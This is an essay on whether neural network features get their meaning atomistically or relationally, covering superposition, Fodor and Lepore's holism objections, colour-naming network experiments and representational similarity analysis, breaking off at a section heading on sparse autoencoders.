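# Relational and Atomistic Accounts of Meaning in Neural Network Features

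## Two ways a feature could have meaning

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind today's language models. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers and produces a long list of numbers at each one. Researchers search these lists for features, which are patterns that each stand for a single property or concept, such as Arabic text, a happy tone, or the Golden Gate Bridge. When they find a feature, they label it, which implies that it has a meaning.

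Researchers and philosophers disagree about where such a meaning comes from. On an atomistic account, a feature has its meaning independently of the network's other features. On a relational account, it has its meaning through its relations to other features, so nothing in a network could mean "Monday" if the network had no way to represent Tuesday or a week. Both positions are older than the networks. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave atomism its best-known modern defence, and the relational tradition goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who died in 1913. Many interpretability researchers have hoped to understand a model by listing its features one at a time. Atomism fits naturally with that hope, but it is not obvious how far the hope depends on atomism.

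### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one input. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of graph paper, the several thousand numbers typical of a language model's activation give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A direction is a line through that space, and researchers use how far an activation extends along it to measure how strongly something is present.

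Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a layer holds just two numbers. Mentions of cats move the activation along the direction (1, 0), and a happy tone moves it along (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1. A text that is about cats with strength 2 and happy with strength 1 then gives

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The dot product of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the cat and happy directions, it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. It runs from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Both arrows here have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

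Reading the cat strength from (2.6, 0.8) by taking the dot product with the cat direction gives 2.6, which is too high. The happy direction leans towards the cat direction, so some of the happiness is included in the reading. Researchers call this interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a similar cat-and-happy example to show that a better choice of reading vector removes it. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction, and its dot product with the activation is exactly 2. For happiness, (0, 1.25) gives exactly 1. The vector that writes a feature into an activation can therefore differ from the vector that reads it out. A clean reading only requires each reading vector to be at right angles to the other feature's writing vector.

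Probing means training a simple model, often just a reading vector like these, to recover a chosen property from activations. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding some amount of a direction, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to that, and so on, which lets researchers plot a space of thousands of dimensions in two or three. As Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model relies on it. To show that the model relies on it, researchers have to intervene.

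### Why directions suggest a list

Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions that add together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularized the phrase and divides the hypothesis into two properties. Activations are decomposable if researchers can describe them in terms of independently understandable features. They are linear if each feature has its own direction. The activation is then x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …, where each x is a feature's strength and each W is its direction. One reason to expect this is that most of the computation in a layer is linear, so the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction.

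*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, but the hypothesis remains loosely defined. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separated a weak version, on which networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, on which they represent all features that way. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly unfalsifiable, because finding that one model doesn't represent one feature as a direction doesn't rule out such representations for other features or in other models.

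A layer with d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and language models appear to need far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to represent five artificial features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes features to interfere with one another, but this interference falls as features become rarer, because they are less often active together.

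Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to represent m features when at most k are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needs to grow only like k log(m/k). If each feature must be readable by a dot product, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and their lower bound is close to that. Doubling k then roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required, while doubling m adds only a fixed amount for a given k. So a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its width, provided each input uses few of them.

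Put these ideas together and the list suggests itself. Smith describes the reasoning: if every feature is a direction, and every direction has a single meaning that a person could grasp in isolation, then a big enough catalogue is a complete description of the model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, supply a mathematical case that the right catalogue is unique. They assume that the linear hypothesis holds exactly, that no input needs more than K features, and that inputs are varied enough to exercise every combination of K. No rival list can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features per input, and any rival with fewer entries must, for some input, use at least twice K. They illustrate the pressure with someone who looks out each day at a tree beside a sidewalk. This person might coin one word, "sidewalktree", for the pair.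 To report a tree alone they would need a second coinage, "nosidewalk", and would end up with as many words as before and longer descriptions. In tests on two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a learned list of some 4,000 had matches in every longer list up to 131,072. (They learned the lists with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions.)

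That is good evidence that the code has stable parts, but much weaker evidence for atomism about meaning, because the uniqueness theorem would hold just as well for directions that stood for nothing. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text that can exist independently of any language model, so they assume from the outset an answer to the question of what a feature's meaning depends on. Even decomposability, as Elhage and colleagues state it, is a weaker claim than atomism. It requires only that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of the other features, so that "cat" means cat in happy and unhappy texts alike. A relational theorist can accept this and still hold that "cat" would mean something else in a network that had no features for animals or dogs.

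### Fodor's atomism

Fodor's central claim in *Concepts* (1998) is that meeting the conditions for having one concept never requires meeting the conditions for having another (quoted in Stainton and Viger's 2000 review). According to the summary in PhilPapers' *Atomist Theories of Concepts*, a concept's role relative to ANIMAL or FURRY has nothing to do with what makes it the concept CAT. *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content* (2020) gives the example of WATCH, which can play an almost arbitrarily bizarre part in someone's beliefs and still be the concept WATCH. A person who thought watches were a species of ticking beetle would have false beliefs about watches, and would need the concept WATCH to have those beliefs.

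Something other than relations between concepts must then fix meaning, and for Fodor it is a causal or informational link to the world. In the simplest version of this view, a mental symbol means dog because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light may also cause the symbol, so the view must explain why the symbol means dog, which makes the fox case a mistake, and not dog-or-fox. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's answer was asymmetric dependence, on which foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it even if foxes never did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, there is no general agreement on how to separate the causes that fix meaning from the rest. Atomism could be true even if these causal accounts fail, because denying that concepts depend on one another is separate from explaining what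 links them to the world.

Interpretability researchers often label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking what those texts have in common. This method in effect applies a causal theory of content, so it also faces the disjunction problem. A feature that fires on Arabic prose may stand for the language, the alphabet, or whatever the two share in the sample. A language model trained only on text also has no direct contact with dogs, though Millière and Buckner think it arguably has an indirect link to them through the people who wrote about them.

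### The relational tradition

In the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his students and colleagues compiled from notes of his lectures, Saussure objects to the idea that a language is a list of names for things, because it assumes that concepts existed before words. He distinguishes a word's signification, roughly the concept it conveys, from its value, which it has by its place among the other words of the language. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can have the same signification, but they differ in value because English has another word, *mutton*, for the meat, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) quotes Saussure's statement that a word's value "results solely from the simultaneous presence of the others".

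An atomist can reply that *mouton* applies to the animal and the meat while *sheep* applies only to the animal, and that this difference in their links to the world is enough to explain their difference in meaning. The presence of *mutton* may explain how *sheep* came to have its narrower range without being part of what *sheep* means. The same distinction between origin and meaning applies to neural networks. Training shapes all of a network's features together, so each exists partly because of the others. Atomists can accept this, but the relational claim also requires that the relations make each feature's meaning what it is now.

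The distributional hypothesis is the most influential idea in computing to come from structural linguistics. Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote three years later, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces how this idea led to word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers based on its use in a large body of text. One version of word2vec, a 2013 program, hides a word, averages the lists of the words around it, predicts the word whose list is nearest to that average, and adjusts the lists after every error. The program receives no information about what any word refers to, yet subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Such arithmetic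 is less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one test of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

Arseniev-Koehler's *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021) separates two readings of the distributional hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's meaning correlates with its pattern of use, whatever meaning consists in. On the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning. The success of word embeddings supports the weak reading, but this is not enough to vindicate Saussure, because an atomist can accept the weak reading too. Even if words get their meanings from links to the world, people who write about the world will still put "sheep" near "wool".

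Conceptual role semantics extends the relational idea from words to thought. It holds that a concept's meaning is its role in inference and thinking, which includes what leads a thinker to apply the concept and what follows from applying it. Ned Block's 1986 version also includes links to perception and action, so a concept's role need not consist only of its relations to other concepts. The theory's standing difficulty is holism, the view that each concept's meaning depends on all the others in the same system. If so, a new belief about sheep could change every concept a person has, and two people who disagree about anything may share no concepts. Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection forcefully. Some researchers now apply the theory to language models.

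### Content, format and unit

Atomists and relational theorists disagree about the content question, which is what makes a feature mean what it means. The format question is how the model physically encodes a concept, whether as a direction, a region, a curve or something else. The unit question is what researchers should isolate, name and intervene on when they explain a model. The word "feature" makes these questions easy to confuse. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher writing for interpretability researchers, notes that Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for something in the input, such as a dog's snout, and occasionally for the part of the network that detects it. Philosophers call the first a content and the second a vehicle.

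How a model stores a concept does not settle what gives the concept its meaning. A model could store SHEEP as one clean direction that any probe can read, and the direction could still owe its meaning to its relations. Suppose that activating it makes "wool" and "flock" more likely later in the text and "roast" less likely, while activating MUTTON does the opposite. A conceptual role theorist would say that these connections make the concept SHEEP, and that the direction is only where the model stores it.

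In the small network of Elhage and colleagues, the format of the features is relational but their content is not. Each of the five features stands for one artificial input variable because the experimenters set it up that way, and it would still stand for that variable if the other four vanished. Its position does depend on the others, since they determine whether it sits at a right angle to another feature, sits at a corner of a pentagon, or is left out entirely.

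As for the unit, even if "cat" has its meaning entirely on its own, the correct reading vector for cats depends on where the happy direction lies, so a researcher who wants to measure either one cleanly has to know about both. The same overlap affects steering. The direction that researchers extract from contrasting examples may include other properties that co-occurred in them, a risk that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) connects with superposition. Conversely, someone who thinks that meaning is entirely relational can still steer with a single direction and learn a good deal from the result.

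### Four senses of "relational"

The word "relational" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the experiments relevant to the dispute do not all test the same one.

A feature could have meaning through its distances from other features. Stine and Deitrick treat the meaning of a set of symbols as the shape defined by the distances between each pair, which does not depend on the particular coordinates. Researchers test this sense of meaning by comparing colour-naming networks and by trying to match concepts across models using only their relations. Its technical weakness is that distances can change without affecting a model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a linear transformation to a set of word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow. Such a transformation could take the cosine similarity of the cat and happy directions from 0.6 to 0 without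 changing any output. Which distances count as real therefore depends on a choice of measure, though a network's architecture may limit that choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the linear hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

A feature could also get its meaning from contrast with alternatives. Structuralists held that pairs such as "good" and "evil" define each other by opposition. Word embeddings tend to place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together because they appear in similar sentences. Researchers capture a contrast by subtraction. For example, they subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and see where the names of occupations fall along the resulting line. The meaning of "sheep" may depend on its contrast with "mutton" without depending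 on every other word in English, so this sense of meaning is less open to the objection of holism. The choice of contrast also matters in experiments on networks that play the board game Othello, where using "mine or yours" instead of "black or white" affects what a probe can read.

A relation may also be a causal role in computation, meaning what activates a feature and what the feature then changes. Smith, borrowing from Wittgenstein, writes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter matches nothing in the program's input or output, so no collection of inputs would reveal what it is for. Smith found something similar in small language models, where some features marked singular and plural nouns within a grammatical circuit, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower role.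 Researchers have to trace or change the computation to settle claims of this kind, because distances between activations do not settle them. They have done this with a language model's feature for Texas.

The last sense is the binding of parts within one thought. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same three concepts, so adding the three directions gives the same result for both. To tell the sentences apart, a network must encode who loves whom in some further way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, examine how such mechanisms might affect the search for features. Evidence of binding counts against the idea that a list of active features is enough to describe a thought, but not against atomism. Fodor also held that concepts combine into structured thoughts, and PAUL can mean Paul in both sentences independently of the other concepts.

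## Colour-naming networks and the dispute over comparing concepts

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that concepts are positions in a neural network's activation space, and that the closer two positions are, the more alike the concepts are in meaning. This view, known as state-space semantics, is relational in that it concerns distances between concepts. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit it with explaining several findings in psychology. For example, people largely agree about which things resemble one another, and they identify a word faster when a related word comes just before it. Both findings would make sense if related concepts were close together in a space that people share.

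In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what it means for two people to share a space. Churchland compares concepts by their positions in the same space, but two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. Since these are supposed to be spaces of meaning, their dimensions must stand for the same properties. To find out whether two people share the concept DOG, we would first have to find out whether their dimensions share meanings, which is the same problem again. Brains also differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect, so one person's dimensions may have no counterparts in another's. Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland could not accept that people share no concepts, because that would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible.

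The philosopher Laakso and the computer scientist Cottrell answered with an experiment. They agreed with Fodor and Lepore that state-space semantics makes each meaning depend on relations to other representations, but they argued that those relations can be compared across two systems.

### Comparing distances

Researchers already had an informal way to make such comparisons. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg drew tree diagrams of the activations in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, and found the hard "c" next to "k" and the vowels grouped apart from the consonants. Researchers can compare two such trees by eye, but this doesn't give a numerical measure of their similarity.

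Laakso and Cottrell gave the same items to two networks and recorded the activation each item produced. They measured the distance between every pair of activations within each network, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network for m items. They then correlated the two sets of distances.

Suppose the distances between three colour samples are 3, 4 and 5 in one network, and the distances between the same pairs are 6, 8 and 10 in another. The average distances are 4 and 8, so the distances differ from their averages by −1, 0 and 1 in the first network and by −2, 0 and 2 in the second. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares, √(2 × 8) = 4, which gives 1, the highest possible value. The calculation uses only the distances between samples, not their positions along any axis, so the first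 network could have two units in the layer and the second fifty, and no unit in one need correspond to any unit in the other.

By design, the measure is unaffected by some differences between spaces. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in a space leaves their distances unchanged, and stretching the space evenly leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation also stays the same if every distance grows by the same amount, which is a drawback because two spaces can then score perfectly without having the same shape. For example, distances of 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with distances of 13, 14 and 15, but the first triangle has a right angle while the largest angle in the second is about 67 degrees. The measure also leaves out what the rest of the network does with these activations. Computing it requires knowing which point in one network goes with which point in the other,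 so Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point with the stimulus that produced it.

### Four ways to encode a colour

In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to label colours as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The inputs were spectrophotometer readings, which record light at different wavelengths, from 627 colour samples.

They reduced each reading to 12 numbers and encoded these in several ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding scaled the 12 numbers to between 0 and 1. The binary encoding wrote each number as eight binary digits, for 96 inputs. The Gaussian encoding turned each number into a bump of activity spread over five inputs. The sequential encoding left out the reading and gave the network only the sample's place in the data file, as three digits from 001 to 627. Because the file listed the 115 reds first,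 then 120 yellows, and so on, a sample's place still carried some information about its colour.

Each network had a middle layer of three units, called hidden units, between its inputs and outputs. Because it had five colour names to learn, it could not reserve one hidden unit for each, so it had to represent the colours as combinations of activity. This only partly answers the format question for these networks, but it rules out the simplest atomistic format, with one unit per colour.

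Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, each network starting from different random weights. For each network, they computed the 196,251 distances between pairs of the 627 samples in the hidden layer. The distances in any two networks with the same encoding had a correlation above 0.87. Across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, every correlation was above 0.8. Correlations between the sequential networks and the rest were somewhat lower.

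The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real encoding with 61 numbers per sample. Networks with only one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten arranged the samples in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.934 between networks using the same encoding. But the correlation between networks using different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mainly to shorter training.

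These results answer one part of the 1992 challenge. Churchland used them to argue that similarity can be defined for networks with very different structures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism agrees.

### Did the shared labels produce the agreement?

The comparison between "species" is less dramatic than it sounds, because the networks started from similar arrangements of inputs. The real, binary and Gaussian encodings are three ways of writing the same 12 numbers. When Laakso and Cottrell applied their measure to the inputs, they were surprised to find that the real and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs at about 0.6 with both. Still, the networks did not merely copy these arrangements, since in the second experiment the hidden layers of the networks with the real encoding had an average correlation of just 0.232 with their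 inputs.

All the networks also learned the same five names, which alone could produce a high score. Suppose training makes each network collapse all samples of a colour into a single point, and each network places its five points independently of the others. If the colours have similar numbers of samples, about a fifth of all pairs are two samples of the same colour, with a distance of zero in every network. If the remaining distances have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, the expected correlation between two networks is roughly 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2²), or 0.83, even though the distances between different colours in one network are unrelated to those in the other.

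A correlation above 0.8 may therefore show little more than that two networks sort the same samples into the same groups. State-space semantics requires more, because on that view the meaning of "blue" depends partly on blue lying nearer to purple than to yellow. One could test whether the networks share such relations by correlating only the distances between samples of different colours, or by training some networks to sort the samples into other categories, but the 1998 paper does neither.

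But shared labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the real and sequential networks in the second experiment also learned the same names and agreed at only 0.3. The arrangement in a hidden layer seems to depend on both the information a network receives and the names it must produce, and perhaps also on how long it trains.

### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Churchland called the colour experiments "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the experiments answered a different question. In a semantic space, the dimensions stand for properties, so a concept's position records what someone takes to be true of the thing. In a neural space, the dimensions are neurons, and a position records how active each one is. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces, and Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had assumed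 without argument that this was a way of comparing semantic spaces.

One of Fodor and Lepore's objections is that Churchland needs something to make one choice of dimensions for semantic space right and another wrong. He illustrates the space with faces, placed according to features such as nose width, so that similar-looking faces are close together. If we replace nose width with the person's weight, similar-looking faces are no longer close together. Fodor and Lepore ask why we should place apples in a space of colours, where they come out typically red, rather than place red in a space of fruits, where it comes out typically apple-coloured.

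Correlating distances avoids this problem as they state it, because nobody has to say what the axes stand for and rotating them makes no difference. But the researcher still has to make similar choices about which layer to record, how to measure distance, and which items to present. A network's behaviour does not determine which distances are the real ones, as the case of word embeddings showed. A comparison that uses only colour samples can reveal agreement only about how those samples differ.

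Fodor and Lepore also argue that state-space semantics leads to a regress. If APPLE is the concept it is partly because of its position on a dimension of redness, that dimension must already have a meaning. Deriving this meaning from the dimension's relation to APPLE would be circular, and if it comes from a position in some further space, the dimensions of that space need meanings too. They read Churchland as stopping the regress by saying that the basic dimensions get their meaning from causal links to the world. They reply that if a causal link to red things is enough to give RED its meaning, a causal link to dogs should be enough for DOG, and positions in a space are then not needed to explain meaning.

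A strict relational theorist can refuse the first step. On this view no dimension has a meaning in advance. All the meanings are settled together, much as a set of simultaneous equations settles its unknowns. This avoids the regress, but simultaneous equations can have several solutions, and a pattern of distances can likewise fit several sets of things. Three musical notes can lie 3, 4 and 5 apart just as easily as three colours can. In the colour experiments, the stimulus labels ruled out such alternatives, and those labels record what caused each activation. The method thus used causal links to establish which points were about the same sample, and used distances to ask whether the networks arranged the samples alike. (Researchers have since tried to match concepts without any such labels.)

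A relational theorist can still adopt a mixed theory like Ned Block's, in which causal links fix meaning at the edges of a network and relations fix it inside. But Fodor and Lepore's question about DOG is a good challenge to this theory. Red samples cause characteristic patterns in a colour network's hidden layer about as reliably as they cause characteristic inputs, so someone who lets causes fix the meaning of the inputs needs a reason not to let them fix the meaning of the hidden patterns too.

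Another objection concerns people with different beliefs. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and black rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles and at least as abstract as the natural numbers. Their concepts match on every dimension they share. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two concepts of ROCK are similar, and they find nothing in state-space semantics that determines how much the extra dimensions should count. They make the same point with a more ordinary example, in which one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara.

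The colour experiments barely address the problem of comparing concepts between people with different beliefs. They varied the number of hidden units, but networks with the same encoding all learned the same names for the same samples from the same kind of information. The sequential networks come closest to people with different beliefs because they received different information about the samples, and agreement was weakest in their case.

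The step from neural spaces to semantic ones still needs justification. Fodor and Lepore point out that even a perfect way of matching brain states across brains of different sizes would not show that the matched states had the same content. Laakso and Cottrell assume, following state-space semantics, that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points. If this assumption holds, researchers can use their method to compare meanings, which defends the theory against the charge that it is unworkable. But the method gives no independent reason to think that distances make up meaning.

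The sequential networks even give some reason to doubt it. They received only positions in a list, with no information about light. On a causal theory, their hidden patterns arguably represented sections of that list, and matched colours only because of how someone had sorted it. Yet in the first experiment, the distances between these patterns correlated with those in the light-reading networks only somewhat less than the light-reading networks' distances did with each other.

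One of Fodor and Lepore's arguments goes further than their case requires. Churchland had suggested matching a smaller neural space to part of a larger one. In reply, Fodor and Lepore imagine a pattern of activity that makes an animal flee, and then imagine putting the same neurons, with their connections to one another intact, into a bigger brain. The same pattern might now do something else or nothing at all, because its function depends on what else the neurons connect to. This is a fair objection to classifying brain states by position alone, but it helps relational theorists who identify meaning with causal role, since they also think that connections matter and that position is not enough. Fodor and Lepore say explicitly that they are not treating content as a matter of function themselves.

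### The same method in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a practical version of the problem of different dimensions. To compare a monkey's brain with a person's, or either with a computer model, they would have to decide which neuron or unit in one corresponds to which in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described this difficulty in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which named the now standard method.

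The steps of representational similarity analysis (RSA) are close to Laakso and Cottrell's. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how researchers record a pattern of activity for each stimulus, build a table of how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, and correlate the tables from two systems. A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. Researchers often compare the tables with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities from smallest to largest. *Introduction to representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) includes Laakso and Cottrell's longer paper of 2000 among the references for the method. RSA also draws on older work in psychology that inferred mental spaces from people's judgements of similarity.

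A researcher can use RSA without accepting state-space semantics, by treating similar distances only as a sign that two systems process images in similar ways. But Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation", which is close to Churchland's view.

### High scores from different properties

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, asked whether two systems could get a high RSA score while relying on different properties of their inputs. They began with an artificial case in which each object has two features and can be plotted as a point on a plane. One system's internal geometry depends on the straight-line distance between objects, while the other's depends on the angle between them, measured from the origin.

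In one set of objects, birds and bicycles form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are about 9.9 apart, at an angle of about 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and the systems' geometries correlate strongly. In another set, dogs and aeroplanes form clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also about 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin. The system that uses distance still separates the clusters, while the system that uses angle largely fails to, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed.

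The next experiment used VGG-16, a much larger network for recognizing images, and a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. Dujmović and colleagues trained one copy of the network on the original photographs and other copies on photographs with a single added pixel, whose location indicated the category. The copies trained with the pixel classified the altered images perfectly but performed near chance without it, because they had learned to use nothing else. The copy trained on the original photographs did equally well with or without the pixel.

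For one group of networks, the researchers put the pixels for two categories close together if the ordinary network represented those categories as similar, and far apart if it did not. When all the images contained the pixel, the RSA score between these networks and the ordinary one was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry or reversed it. Without the pixel, all the scores were low.

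Dujmović and colleagues also applied the same method to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. They placed small patches in the images to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' neural activity. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

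In all these cases the experimenters had deliberately copied one system's geometry into the images. The last experiment tested whether a similar match could arise without such copying. It used human brain data and six categories that form a natural hierarchy: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels using only the hierarchy, not the brain data, so that pixels for living things were close together and pixels for faces closer still. The resulting networks again matched the human geometry as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random pixel locations gave a significantly lower score.

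Real images have many properties that follow such a hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture. A system that used only shape and one that used only texture might therefore get a high similarity score when compared. Dujmović and colleagues do not claim that this explains the published similarities between networks and brains, since nobody has identified which properties of the existing image collections are responsible. In their 2024 paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they see reason for concern because researchers often describe high-scoring networks as good models of biological vision even though the same networks fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

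These experiments support Fodor and Lepore's warning about inferring similar content from neural similarity, at least for anyone who thinks that content depends on links to the world. On the altered images, the ordinary network and the matching pixel network give the same names and have nearly the same geometry, but the ordinary network responds to what dogs look like and the pixel network to the location of a dot. A causal theorist would conclude that only the ordinary network has anything that means dog. The experiments also support the 1999 paper's more general point that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. In RSA, the choice of images largely determines the respects in which two systems are compared.

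These results do not refute relational accounts. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, someone who thinks that meaning consists in distances can say that two systems with the same distances have similar representations by definition. Such a theorist still has to explain why the similarity disappears when the pixel is removed. I think the theorist's best answer is that a few hundred images give only a sample of a system's relations, while its full geometry covers every image it could process. On this view, the two networks differ in their full geometry, so they do not share meanings. That answer is consistent, but it makes sameness of meaning much harder to establish than a single correlation suggests, and it makes the meaning of each representation depend on even more relations.

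### Is relational meaning unstable?

Word2vec is a concrete example of the worry about holism. If someone adds a few documents about farming to its training text and retrains it from a new random start, the list of numbers for almost every word will change, including words unrelated to farming.

The usual reply is that the coordinates can change while the relative positions stay much the same, and the colour networks provide some evidence for this. In their second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained ten networks with five hidden units on each of two encodings, starting each network from different random weights. The average correlation between networks was 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one. A new random start can give a network quite different coordinates, but it had little effect on the distances between positions.

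If one of the 627 colour samples moves and the others stay where they are, 626 of the 196,251 distances between samples change, or about 0.3%. Strictly speaking, every sample now has a different set of relations, but for each sample that stayed in place, only one of its 626 distances has changed. Holism about meaning therefore does not imply that meanings are unstable, provided that sameness of meaning can come in degrees.

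The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the reply. When one sample moves, all 626 of its distances to the other samples change, but the overall correlation hardly does. Two people's concepts could therefore match very well on average and still differ badly on the concept they are arguing about. Stability across random starts also does not show that a concept stays stable when its owner learns something new, which is the case that matters most for holism.

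In 2003 the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a related objection about collateral information, the other things a person knows about whatever a concept refers to. Two people may know entirely different facts about their grandmothers' names, appearance, ages and characters. If all these facts shape their activations for GRANDMOTHER, the activations will be very different, even though both people have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states.

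Comparing distances instead of activations reduces the problem somewhat. Two people with different grandmothers may both place GRANDMOTHER closer to GRANDFATHER than to LIGHTBULB. But collateral information can affect distances too. Someone whose grandmother was a sailor may place GRANDMOTHER unusually close to SHIP. A relational theorist could count only certain relations, such as the one between being a grandmother and being a parent's mother. This requires a way to separate the connections that belong to a concept's meaning from those that reflect beliefs about the world. Philosophers call this the analytic–synthetic distinction, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that it exists.

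Fodor and Lepore also deny that similarity of meaning could replace sameness of meaning. A theory of meaning should specify when "Nixon is dead" is true, and being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead but doesn't make the sentence true. Sameness also matters in explaining behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a zircon, however similar the two are. An animal needs to respond to the difference between a landscape with a hungry tiger in it and one without, even if they look very much alike. Fodor and Lepore add that similarity is not enough to explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their words.

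The diamond and tiger examples are less damaging than they look. State-space semantics treats neighbouring concepts as distinct, and a network can place DIAMOND and ZIRCON close together while still responding to them differently. A relational theorist needs degrees of similarity mainly to compare one mind with another, and an approximate match may be enough for successful communication. The Nixon example is harder to answer, because distances between concepts do not determine where the line between the dead and the nearly dead actually falls. The theorist must either add something that does, such as a causal link, or stop requiring a theory of meaning to supply exact truth conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most connectionists who favour similarity take some version of the second course, rejecting or modifying the standard requirements while trying to respect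 the facts about human language.

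## The Einstein feature and the search for indivisible units

Researchers can compare two networks by their distances without naming any direction in either. From about 2023, many interpretability researchers instead tried to list a model's features one at a time. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Peng and colleagues also used to learn their lists of directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, link this work to Elhage and colleagues' hope to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". A complete list might let researchers check that a model will never lie.

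### How a sparse autoencoder works

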